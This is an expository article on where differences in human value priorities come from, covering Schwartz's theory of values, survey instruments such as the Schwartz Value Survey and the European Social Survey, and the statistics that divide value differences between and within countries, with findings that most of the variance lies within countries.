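# Where Differences in Human Values Come From: Culture, Individuals and Measurement

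## What value priorities are and how surveys measure them

In social psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, freedom or respect for tradition, that guides a person's choices and judgements. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of thousands of people about such goals, and the average answers differ between countries. The sources of these differences are harder to establish. Growing up in one society rather than another may have shaped what people care about. Or the populations may differ in makeup, with one older or more religious than the other. A questionnaire can also create a difference if people in one country choose higher ratings whatever the question. The subtitle of Fischer and Schwartz's (2011) *Whence differences in value priorities?* lists these possibilities as "Individual, cultural, or artifactual sources". An artefact here is a difference in scores that comes from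 the measurement and not from the values. Shalom Schwartz also devised the theory of values that supplies most of the vocabulary for this debate.

### Values, attitudes, norms and traits

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values differ from attitudes and norms because they hold across situations. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, and a norm is a group's expectation about how to behave in a particular setting. For example, a woman's concern for nature is a value, her opposition to a new motorway is an attitude, and her colleagues' expectation that everyone will cycle to the office is a norm.

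A personality trait describes how someone tends to think, feel or behave, whether or not that person approves of it. A person may be disorganised by temperament and still value order. Traits and values are correlated to some degree. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) note a strong correlation between valuing self-direction and the trait of openness. When they reanalysed an older data set and separated independence of thought from independence of action, independence of thought alone accounted for the correlation.

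### Why priority is relative

Most people think well of security, freedom and kindness, so a high rating for security reveals little about a person. It is more informative to know what the person would give up for it. A value priority is how important a person holds one value to be relative to that person's other values. Suppose that Ana and Boris each rate five values from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important):

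| Value | Ana | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 |
| Universalism | 6 | 2 |
| Security | 5 | 5 |
| Tradition | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Both give security a 5. For Ana, that is 0.4 below her average rating, and she rates three other values higher. For Boris, it is 1.4 above his average, and he rates no other value higher. If a government proposes to read private messages to catch criminals, Ana will probably object and Boris will probably agree. Centring, which means subtracting each person's average from their ratings, shows this difference in their priorities.

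Schwartz focuses on how people rank their values because almost any act bears on several values at once. Going to church, in his example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends on which set of values matters more to them. People are seldom aware of this weighing; according to Schwartz (2022), values come to mind mainly when an action would serve one and damage another.

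### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his list of ten values from three requirements that he thinks every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for instance, follows from the second and third, since people who never restrain their impulses cannot cooperate for long. The right-hand column shows how Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the ten values.

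| Value | Goal | Finer divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | None |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
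| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to inherited customs and ideas | Tradition (humility became separate) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Tradition and conformity both put the self below social expectations. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes them by whom or what a person defers to. Conformity means deferring to parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and religious ideas fixed in the past.

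The table lists the values in their order around the theory's circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. A promotion, for example, can bring both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict because the same act rarely serves both. Time spent getting ahead can't be spent helping a friend, and seeking novelty weakens old customs. The circle can be summarised as two oppositions: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. A person can still hold opposed values, since people can pursue them in different acts and at different times.

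The evidence for the circle comes from correlations. Researchers ask people to rate many specific values and then use multidimensional scaling, which places values close together on a map when people tend to rate them alike. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, drew on 97 samples from 44 countries. By the time of his proposal for the European survey, the total had reached 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, and the maps broadly supported the ten values and their order. However, only 16 of those samples represented a whole nation or region. Most of the rest were students or schoolteachers, so the data cover many countries but a narrower range of people within them. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought the list had missed, and these fit within the existing ten.

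The circle also predicts how values relate to opinions. If an opinion correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should weaken step by step around the circle and become negative on the far side. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition, much as the theory implies.

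People in different countries can share the same circle of values and still differ in their priorities. People in two countries may all feel torn between novelty and custom, while far more of them in one country choose custom. The shared structure makes it meaningful to compare their priorities, because "tradition" has roughly the same relation to other goals in both places.

Schwartz has always described the circle of values as a continuum, like the colours, so where one value ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. The refined theory of 2012 divides the circle into 19 values: the 17 in the right-hand column (counting the undivided ones once each), plus humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues tested the list on 6,059 people in ten countries and could distinguish all 19 statistically. The finer division can matter. In a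 study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, people who valued the security of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but valuing personal safety was not linked to that view.

### The questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, the oldest instrument built on the theory, people rate each of 56 or 57 short items "as a guiding principle in your life". One item is "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". The task is abstract, and people with little schooling find it hard.

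Schwartz therefore designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never mentions values. The full version has 40 portraits, each describing a person in a sentence or two. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait, for power, begins "It is important to him to be rich". Researchers infer respondents' values from the portraits they say are like them. Schwartz and his collaborators simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

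The European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of residents aged 15 and over, has included a 21-item version since its first round in 2002. Three of the portraits measure universalism, and two measure each of the other values. For tradition, the documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute, lists one portrait of a person who follows family or religious customs and another that begins "It is important to him/her to be humble and modest". In the refined theory, the second would count as humility. A country where people are modest but care little for custom could therefore get a moderate score for tradition. The survey is now moving to questionnaires that people fill in themselves, and *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a new version with 20 shorter, gender-neutral items.

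Scores from the two Schwartz instruments correlate only moderately. When Israeli students answered both, the correlation between their two scores for the same value was 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. Both instruments are meant to measure the same values, so a good part of any single score depends on how the researcher asked.

The World Values Survey is older and covers more countries. It has covered more than 90 since 1981, according to the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey*, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. Many of its questions concern opinions, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable (on a scale from 1 to 10) or which qualities, such as independence or obedience, children should learn at home. The 2005/2006 wave added portraits in Schwartz's style, but only one for each of his ten values. Fischer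 and Schwartz used all three sources: the Schwartz Value Survey for students and teachers in 67 countries, the portraits for representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey for representative samples in 62 countries.

### Hofstede, Inglehart and Welzel

Other researchers mean different things by values. Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees to compare 53 nations and regions on four dimensions, including individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept inequality of rank). His dimensions distinguish between countries, not individuals, and most of his questions concern work. Ronald Inglehart started with individuals and their upbringing. He argued that people who grow up in scarcity come to prize economic and physical security (materialist values), while those who grow up in safety come to prize self-expression and a say in decisions (postmaterialist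 values). Christian Welzel extended postmaterialist values into a scale of self-expression values, covering sexual morality, autonomy and equality between the sexes.

Inglehart's questions ask respondents to choose goals for their country, such as "fighting rising prices" or protecting freedom of speech. Schwartz objects that these choices change with events. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" classifies more people as materialists when unemployment is high and fewer when inflation is high. He was arguing for his own scale, but a later comparison also suggests that the approaches are not interchangeable. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, gave several of the scales to 762 members of a German online panel. As one would expect, postmaterialism and self-expression correlated positively with universalism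 and self-direction and negatively with security and with tradition and conformity, but no correlation exceeded 0.4. Researchers who report that two countries differ in "values" therefore need to name the scale they used.

### One gap, three explanations

Country A might average 4.6 for tradition on the 21-item questionnaire's six-point scale, and country B might average 4.1.

The cultural explanation is that life in A presses people towards custom. Its schools, holidays and families present inherited ways as the right ones, so that the same child would have come to rank tradition higher after growing up in A than after growing up in B. Groups have priorities about what people ought to do, as Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, points out, and not only individuals. (Schwartz has a separate theory of culture, which places it outside individual minds.)

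The individual explanation is that countries differ because different kinds of people live in them. Temperament, schooling, work, private experience and age all shape priorities. Schwartz expects tradition to matter more to older people, because familiar ways of doing things demand less of them and retirement leaves fewer opportunities for novelty or success. If country A has more old people, its average score for tradition will be higher, which researchers call a composition effect.

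The artefactual explanation is that the people of A only appear to rank tradition higher. They may give every portrait a high rating, or they may be modest and score high on the humility item, which counts towards the tradition score. The translated wording may also mean something different in A's language, which would be a failure of measurement invariance.

All three explanations can apply to the same half-point gap. Suppose people in A average 4.5 across all 21 portraits and people in B average 4.3. Centring then puts tradition 0.1 above the average in A and 0.2 below it in B, which shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose also that in both countries people over fifty score 0.5 higher on centred tradition than younger people, and that they make up 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. The difference in age then accounts for 0.1 of the gap (0.2 × 0.5). The remaining 0.2 may reflect culture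 or anything else the calculation omitted, such as religion, education or a bad translation.

Even the 0.1 attributed to age, which is counted as an individual difference, may partly reflect culture. Inglehart holds that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. If he is right, the over-fifties rank tradition high because of the culture they grew up in.

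## How to divide differences between countries and individuals

A half-point gap between two countries' average tradition scores is wide if nearly everyone in country A scores 4.6 and nearly everyone in country B scores 4.1, but narrow if people in both countries range from 2 to 6. Researchers therefore compare the spread of the country averages with the spread of people around those averages before asking what caused the gap.

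### The parts of a score

Suppose that tradition averages 4.3 across all the countries in a survey and 4.6 in country A, and that a woman in A scores 5.0. Her score has three parts:

score = grand average + country deviation + personal deviation

5.0 = 4.3 + 0.3 + 0.4

A man in country B, where the average is 4.1, may also score 5.0 for tradition, but his score divides into 4.3 − 0.2 + 0.9. His score is further from his country's average than the woman's is from hers.

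The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. (Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the units of the scale itself.) A person's distance from the grand average is the country deviation plus the personal deviation, and its square is

country deviation² + personal deviation² + 2 × country deviation × personal deviation

Within each country the personal deviations add up to zero, because people above the country average balance those below it. The last term therefore averages zero, and the variance splits cleanly:

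total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-country share of the total:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The ICC is 0 when every country has the same average and 1 when countries differ but everyone within each country has the same score. It is called an intraclass correlation because it is also the correlation between the scores of two people from the same country, who in this model share only their country's deviation. If the ICC is 0.10 and a woman scores one standard deviation above the grand average, the best guess for another person from her country is a tenth of a standard deviation above it. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) describes a version that uses ranks instead of raw scores, which suits rating scales whose steps may not be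 equally wide.

Researchers have only samples, so a country's sample average depends partly on whom the interviewers happened to reach. With a within-country variance of 0.90 and ten people per country, chance adds 0.09 to the variance of the averages (0.90 / 10). If the true between-country variance is 0.10, the variance of the sample averages is nearly twice that, at 0.19. With 1,000 people per country, chance adds only 0.0009.

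*Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (Lee and Hancock, 2026) sets out the standard way to allow for this. The "mean square within" is the variance of people around their own country's average, here 0.90. The "mean square between" is the variance of the sample averages multiplied by the number of people per country, here 0.19 × 10 = 1.90. Subtracting 0.90 from 1.90 and dividing by 10 recovers the 0.10.

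### What an ICC of 0.10 looks like

With a between-country variance of 0.10 and a within-country variance of 0.90, the ICC is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 0.10. The standard deviations are 0.32 between countries and 0.95 within them. Two countries whose averages are one between-country standard deviation apart therefore differ by 0.32 / 0.95, or about a third of a within-country standard deviation.

This standardised gap, d, determines how far the two populations overlap if the scores in both countries follow bell curves of equal width. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The two curves have 2Φ(−d/2) of their area in common, about 87 per cent here. A random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one with probability Φ(d/√2), about 59 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

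Other pairs of countries in the same survey lie further apart:

| Gap in between-country standard deviations | Gap in within-country standard deviations (d) | Overlap | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 87% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 74% | 68% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 50% | 83% |

The ICC is 0.10 in every row because it describes the whole set of countries, not a particular pair. For two countries drawn at random, an ICC of 0.10 implies an average gap of 0.38 and an average overlap of 85 per cent, if the country averages also follow a bell curve. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, found similar figures in the World Values Survey. Across all pairs of 60 countries and 22 variables, ten of them Schwartz's values, the average gap was 0.39 and the average overlap was 84 per cent.

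"Ten per cent of the variance" can still sound like less than it is. Matsumoto, Grissom and Dinnel (2001), in *Do Between-Culture Differences Really Mean That People Are Different?*, imagine two cultures of equal size, with culture accounting for 10 per cent of the variance in collectivism. They put the gap at 0.68 standard deviations, which is moderately large by the usual conventions in psychology. If researchers sort people into collectivists and individualists, the same 10 per cent can mean that 66 per cent of one culture are collectivists and 34 per cent of the other. This fits the table. When there are only two groups, each average lies one between-group standard deviation from the midpoint, so the two are two standard deviations apart, as in the middle row. (The small difference from 0.67 is rounding.)

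Overlap figures from different studies are not always comparable. Hanel and colleagues calculate how much of one population's curve lies under the other's. Matsumoto and colleagues use an older measure, Cohen's U1, which is calculated as a percentage of the total area the two curves cover. When the two means are one standard deviation apart, the overlap is 62 per cent by Hanel's definition and 45 per cent by Cohen's.

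Overlap also depends on how much people vary, and small variances make a gap look bigger. On a ten-point scale of trust in science, Libyans averaged 8.92 and Indians 6.05, and the two distributions overlapped by only 42 per cent. Yet the typical respondent in each country was on the trusting side of the scale. Hanel and colleagues therefore also report the distance between the two medians as a share of the whole scale. For this pair it was 37 per cent, the largest for any two of the 60 countries.

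### Statistical significance

Studies often report that countries differ "significantly" on a value. This means that gaps as large as those in the sample would rarely arise if the countries' true averages were equal, but the gaps may still be small.

The usual test divides the mean square between by the mean square within. The result, called F, is around 1 when the true averages are equal. Lee and Hancock's derivation shows that with n people per country it tends towards

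1 + n × ICC / (1 − ICC)

If the ICC is only 0.01, F is about 1.1 with ten people in each country and about 11 with 1,000. In a survey of 20 countries, an F above roughly 1.6 is significant at the conventional 5 per cent level, so the same tiny difference would usually miss that threshold with ten people per country and easily exceed it with 1,000.

Cross-national surveys are so large that nearly every difference between countries is statistically significant. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, and with about 3,000 respondents, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000. Yet the distributions of trust in the two countries overlapped by 80 per cent. Matsumoto and colleagues warn that readers who mistake statistically significant results for differences between people may end up with stereotypes.

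A non-significant result is weak evidence that an ICC is negligible, since the sample may have been too small. Lee and Hancock propose a test for researchers who want to show that an ICC is negligible. The researchers choose a limit in advance, such as 0.05, and call the ICC negligible only if the upper end of its 90 per cent confidence interval is below that limit.

### Agreement within a country

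A low ICC does not mean that people in the same country disagree. Agreement depends on the within-country variance alone, whereas the ICC compares that variance with the spread of the country averages. A common index of agreement, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes along with its rivals, is

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

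If a group chose each option on a six-point rating scale equally often, its answers would have a variance of (6² − 1) / 12, or 2.92. An r_wg of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers vary as much as random ones.

Here are two invented values, rated on a six-point scale in three countries with large samples:

| Value | Country averages | Between-country variance | Within-country variance | ICC | r_wg in each country |
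|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Piety | 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

People within each country largely agree about kindness, and countries do not differ on it at all. Countries do differ on piety, but so do the people within them. A researcher who looked only at the ICC would learn that people from the same country are more alike in piety than people from different countries, but would miss the consensus on kindness. Fischer and Schwartz therefore ask separately how much value priorities vary across countries and how much people within a country share them.

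In the earlier example, where the ICC was 0.10, the within-country variance of 0.90 gives an r_wg of 0.69. Whether that counts as high agreement depends on the baseline. The baseline here is random answering, which is rare in practice. If hardly anyone chooses the two lowest options, r_wg will be fairly high even for a value on which people differ about as much as they do on any. O'Neill lists this as a weakness of the index. The average distance from the group's mean needs no such baseline, but it tends to grow with the number of options on the scale. Conway and Schaller (1998) reviewed further measures, including the percentage of people who give the same answer, and found that each can be misinterpreted.

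### Causes, countries and borders

The between-country variance includes any effect of culture on the averages, as well as composition effects, such as the age difference between A and B, and artefacts that raise or lower everyone's score in one country. Culture also affects the within-country variance. For example, a society that teaches girls to care and boys to win increases the differences among its own members. A norm that every society teaches equally strongly raises all the averages by the same amount and adds nothing to the ICC.

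Researchers nonetheless sometimes name the two parts after causes. In *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe*, Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) divided the variance of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey and treated the within-country part as individual values and the between-country part as cultural values. They reasoned that averaging cancels out people's private experience and heredity and leaves the influence of their shared culture. The split is not evidence for this theory, because it would be the same if the country averages differed only because some populations were older.

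The ICC also depends on which countries and people a study includes. If the survey in the example covered only similar neighbouring countries, the between-country variance might be 0.02 instead of 0.10. The ICC would then fall to 0.02, even though people within each country differed as much as before. A more varied set of countries, with a between-country variance of 0.25, would give an ICC of 0.22. If a study recruited only students, and their within-country variance was 0.50, the ICC would be 0.17 even with the between-country variance still at 0.10.

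Researchers also choose which borders to use. Dülmer and colleagues split Belgium and Switzerland by language and Germany into the former East and West, since language and communist rule may have produced different cultures. Treating Germany as two units moves differences between East and West Germans from within-country to between-country variance.

Treating the countries as a random sample from a larger set does not remove the problem. With 20 countries and 1,000 people in each, Lee and Hancock's formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.19 for an estimated ICC of 0.10. Interviewing more people in the same 20 countries would hardly narrow the interval, because there would still be only 20 country averages to compare.

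### Random error

People misread questions, hesitate between two options or answer differently from one day to the next. These random errors largely cancel out in a country's average, so they add little to the between-country variance. They remain in each person's score, however, and the calculation counts them as differences between individuals, which makes the observed ICC too low.

Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives the correction for data in which the same countries appear year after year. The algebra is the same with people in place of years:

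observed ICC = true ICC × reliability

Reliability here means the share of the total observed variance that reflects real differences. Suppose that 60 per cent of the within-country variance of 0.90 in the example is real, so that 0.54 is real and 0.36 is error. Adding the between-country variance of 0.10 gives a total real variance of 0.64. The reliability is therefore 0.64, and the corrected ICC is 0.10 / 0.64, or about 0.16.

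The 60 per cent applies within countries and the 64 per cent to the scores as a whole, but the gap between these two measures can be much larger. In one of Rosenberg's illustrations, a variable with an observed ICC of 0.75 has a high overall reliability of 0.90, yet only 60 per cent of its variance within countries is real. This is because differences within countries make up only a quarter of the observed variance but contain nearly all the error.

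The correction requires an estimate of the reliability. Rosenberg suggests taking it from a second measure of the same thing, from published studies or from a statistical model of the measurement. If none of these is available, he suggests reporting results for a range of plausible reliabilities. Dülmer and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate each value from several portraits and separate out the random error in each. Such corrections assume that different people's errors are unrelated. If a mistranslated portrait shifts everyone's answers in one country, averaging does not remove the shift, which becomes part of the between-country variance.

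Correcting for random error alone is unlikely to change the conclusion that most of the variance in the example lies within countries. Two countries one between-country standard deviation apart overlap by 87 per cent before the correction and 83 per cent after it. Countries would account for half of the true variance only if eight-ninths of the observed variance within countries were error.

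## How much values differ within and between countries

The ICC of 0.10 in the examples above is invented but realistic. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) cites estimates that culture accounts for 2 to 36 per cent of the variance. Even the highest estimate leaves almost two-thirds of the variance within countries. The range is wide partly because some studies asked about abstract values and others about attitudes to religion or sex.

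### Fischer and Schwartz's three data sets

Fischer and Schwartz put their two questions, about variation across countries and agreement within them, to three sets of data:

| Instrument | Samples | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative | 62 | 84,887 |

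The three data sets make up for one another's weaknesses, so a pattern found in all three is unlikely to come from one questionnaire or one kind of sample. One set samples students and teachers, who are not typical of their countries, and another covers only Europe. The third, the World Values Survey, has representative samples from around the world, but it measures each value with only one portrait, so random error in a person's score is larger.

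Fischer and Schwartz's main result is that people across countries agree more than they disagree about value priorities. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence (roughly, deciding for oneself, being close to others and doing things well) were important everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. They also looked for artefacts, such as habits in using the rating scale, and concluded that these did not explain the results.

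Some of the agreement about important values may still come from the rating scale, because ratings have less room to vary when their average is near the top. If the average on a six-point scale is 3.5, the variance can be as high as 6.25, with half the respondents choosing 1 and half choosing 6. If the average is 5.5, the variance cannot exceed 2.25, because most respondents must be at or near the top.

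Fischer and Schwartz make an exception for conformity. Many psychologists think of culture as a system of meanings that members of a society share and that may differ from those of other societies. A value can measure such cultural differences only if the country averages differ and people within each country largely agree. Neither kindness nor piety would qualify in the earlier invented example, because kindness had the same average everywhere and people in the same country disagreed about piety. In the real data, only conformity was a good candidate. One possible reason is that restraint and rule-following work best when most people expect them of each other, but the variance figures cannot confirm this.

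Religion shows why a high ICC is not enough. According to Palikot and colleagues, about 25 per cent of the variance in the item "devout" in Fischer and Schwartz's data lay between countries. This is a large share, but "devout" is a tradition item, and tradition was not among the values they singled out. Presumably too many devout and indifferent people live in the same countries.

### What "more consensus than disagreement" means

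In Fischer and Schwartz's comparison of countries, people in different countries mostly put the same values near the top. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, had already found a similar order in representative samples from 13 nations, among schoolteachers in 56 and among students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally ranked high, and power ranked low. Average ratings of tradition can differ by half a point between two countries even when people in both rank it below benevolence.

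When 90 per cent of the variance in a value lies within countries, people can usually find someone with very different priorities in their own country. Politicians who speak of a conflict between the values of two nations may overlook larger disagreements among their own voters.

Fischer and Schwartz reject the strong claim that culture determines values, but they do not claim that culture has no influence. If culture determined values, people who grew up in the same country would have nearly the same priorities, and the ICC would be close to 1. An ICC of 0.10 is compatible with the weaker claim that growing up in one country rather than another typically shifts a person's priorities by about a third of a standard deviation. It is equally compatible with composition effects alone, and it does not measure any influence that all cultures have in common.

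The result counts against national cultures only if a culture has to be shared, an assumption that Schwartz himself rejected in 2014.

### Where countries differ most

Surveys cover many topics besides basic values, and countries differ far more on some than on others. Palikot and colleagues analysed 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries. They also analysed a larger data set that included the European Values Study, with about 147,000 people in 88 countries but only 139 variables. They calculated ICCs at four levels: 3,524 residential areas (cities, towns or villages), 791 regions, countries and seven cultural zones.

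Twenty adults from English-speaking countries sorted the questions into topics, and a question stayed in a topic only if at least 60 per cent of them agreed. The table gives the average country-level ICC for six of these topics. The last two columns are calculated from the ICC, assuming, as in the earlier examples, that people's scores and the country averages both form bell curves.

| Topic | Average ICC | Average gap between two countries, in within-country standard deviations | Average overlap |
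|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.76 | 72% |
| Religion | 0.26 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Migration | 0.17 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Corruption | 0.17 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Economy | 0.13 | 0.44 | 83% |
| Science and technology | 0.09 | 0.35 | 86% |

The typical gap between two countries is about twice as wide on sexuality as on science. But no ICC (the share of variance that lies between countries) exceeded 0.50, so even on the questions that divided countries most, people within countries varied at least as much as the country averages did.

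The figures depend somewhat on how questions are grouped into topics. Under the survey's own 14 headings, economic values had an average ICC below 0.10 rather than 0.13. Perceptions of science, membership of organisations and the qualities children should learn were also below 0.10. Trust was 0.11. Religious values, stereotypes, social capital (people's networks and habits of cooperation) and beliefs about groups other than one's own were all above 0.15.

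The result for children's qualities is the most relevant to basic values. Parents who say that a child should learn independence or obedience reveal something about their own values, and Palikot and colleagues treat these answers as an indicator of a society's values. They see the low ICC as support for Fischer and Schwartz. The importance of family also varied very little between countries, while the importance of religion varied a great deal. Conservatives in many countries defend family and religion together, but combining the two in one scale would hide this difference.

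Palikot and colleagues suggest three explanations for the pattern, all devised after they saw the results. Values may differ more on older parts of human life because societies have had longer to diverge, which would fit religion and science but not the wide differences over sexuality and corruption. Values may also vary more on topics that depend on more factors, such as climate, disease and population density in the case of religion. Finally, evolution may leave societies less room to differ on some matters than on others. Children die without care, so every lasting society has to value the family in some form, whereas people can survive under many rules about sex. None of the three explanations accounts for every topic, and the researchers add that they cannot conclude from their figures that cultural norms cause the differences.

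### Countries compared with other groups

Hanel and colleagues, who found an average overlap of 84 per cent between countries, also compared people by sex, age, education, income and religious denomination. Across all six kinds of group, including countries, and all 22 variables, the average overlap was 93 per cent. The medians of two groups were typically only one-twentieth of the scale apart. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, obtained similar results with a further 54,082 people.

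Values overlapped less between countries than between any of the other groups, according to *People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*, a summary of the research on the website Science Trends. If values follow bell curves of equal width, the 84 per cent overlap between countries corresponds to a gap of about 0.40 standard deviations, and the 93 per cent overlap between groups in general to about 0.18. Two countries therefore tend to differ about twice as much as two groups generally do. Country matters more than sex, age or income, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person values.

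Hanel thinks psychologists have given the public a lopsided picture, because over 90 per cent of published findings in the field report significant differences. His example is moral attitudes in Britain and Eastern Europe, where the difference is highly significant but the similarity is 84 per cent. In experiments by Hanel and colleagues, readers understood research results more accurately when they saw the overlap alongside the averages.

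Work values also vary mostly within countries, even though Hofstede designed his dimensions to distinguish between countries. *Differences in work values* (2014) analysed individual answers to questions like Hofstede's and found about 85 per cent of the variance within countries. The remaining 15 per cent lies between countries, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.15, near the middle of the topics in the table above.

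Random error inflates the within-country share of the variance, as *Differences in work values* acknowledges in a note. If a quarter of the total variance were error, the countries' 15 per cent of the total would be 20 per cent of the real variance (0.15 / 0.75), and individuals would account for the other 80 per cent.

Knowing that 80 or 85 per cent of the variance in values lies within countries is of little use to an employer who cannot tell in advance which people differ. The same study therefore also divides the variance by region and socioeconomic class, and concludes that managers should consider both as well as country. It also cites Gerhart and Fang (2005), who reported that values vary more between organisations than between countries. That variation could arise from who applies and who is hired, so it needn't mean that organisations change anyone's values.

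### Value types across Europe

A country's average can hide how much its people differ and how they combine values. Two countries may have the same average for tradition, one because everyone is moderately traditional and the other because half the people are devout and half are indifferent. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt therefore classified people by their whole set of priorities. They used responses to the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey from 61,299 people in 33 countries.

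Their method, latent class analysis, treats a population as a mixture of a few types of people, each with a typical profile of ratings. A program searches for the profiles and the type sizes that make the observed answers most probable. It then gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each type. Magun and colleagues centred the ratings and ignored where people lived. They raised the number of types until one more no longer improved the fit, and settled on six:

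| Type | Share of Europeans | Openness or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Openness, moderately | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 2 | 9% | Conservation, strongly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 3 | 15% | Conservation, weakly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 4 | 38% | Little preference | Little preference |
| 5 | 23% | Conservation, moderately | Self-transcendence, moderately |
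| 6 | 5% | Openness, moderately | Self-enhancement, weakly |

The average member puts success and power above the welfare of others in only one of the six types, which contains 5 per cent of Europeans. This matches the shared ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found. Europeans are more divided over novelty and custom. Members of the largest type have hardly any preferences, and some may simply give every portrait a similar rating.

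Every country had all six types, but in very different proportions. Types 1 and 3, which combine strong concern for others with relative openness, made up 45 per cent of people in the Nordic countries, 41 per cent in Western Europe, 16 per cent in the Mediterranean countries and 12 per cent in the post-communist countries. Type 3 alone accounted for 36 per cent of the French and 4 per cent of Russians.

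These contrasts look larger than those in the overlap figures, although both come from surveys in which most of the variance lies within countries. They look larger because people have been sorted into categories. Matsumoto and colleagues' example of collectivists and individualists showed that a moderate gap in averages can leave one group with twice as many members of a category as another. The presence of every type in every country is not surprising, because when populations overlap as much as European ones do, almost any way of sorting people will put a few from each country into each category. In Turkey, three of the six types each made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the population.

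Magun and colleagues also measured how evenly a country's people are spread over the types. They started from the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different types, which is

1 − (the sum of the squared shares)

For Europe as a whole, the shares in the table give a probability of 0.76, which is 91 per cent of the maximum of 0.83 that six types of equal size would give. Nordic and Western European countries were more evenly divided among the types than post-communist ones, and richer countries more than poorer ones (the correlation with national income per head was 0.55). Magun and colleagues suggest that development begins when a few people adopt the values of more advanced countries. A single round of surveys cannot test that, because it records people's values at only one point in time.

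The number of types is less certain than the general picture. In the published version, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) sorted people in 29 countries into five types, and they described most of the countries, but not all, as likely to have members of every type. In *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014) tested the five types on 155,467 respondents from the 2008, 2010 and 2012 rounds, allowing for differences in how people use the rating scale. The same five types appeared in each round, with similar though not identical profiles, and the share of each type within each country stayed about the same through the economic crisis.

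The conference paper *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* reaches a similar conclusion by treating each person as a mixture of extreme types rather than assigning them to one. People close to each extreme live in every EU member state, and the differences between states are small compared with those within them.

### Why the estimates differ

How much countries appear to differ depends partly on how specific the questions are. Nearly everyone can endorse "freedom" or "helpfulness" in the abstract, but questions about divorce or homosexuality require people to judge a specific issue that laws and religious authorities have often already settled differently in different places. People in two countries may also agree that a value is important but have different acts in mind.

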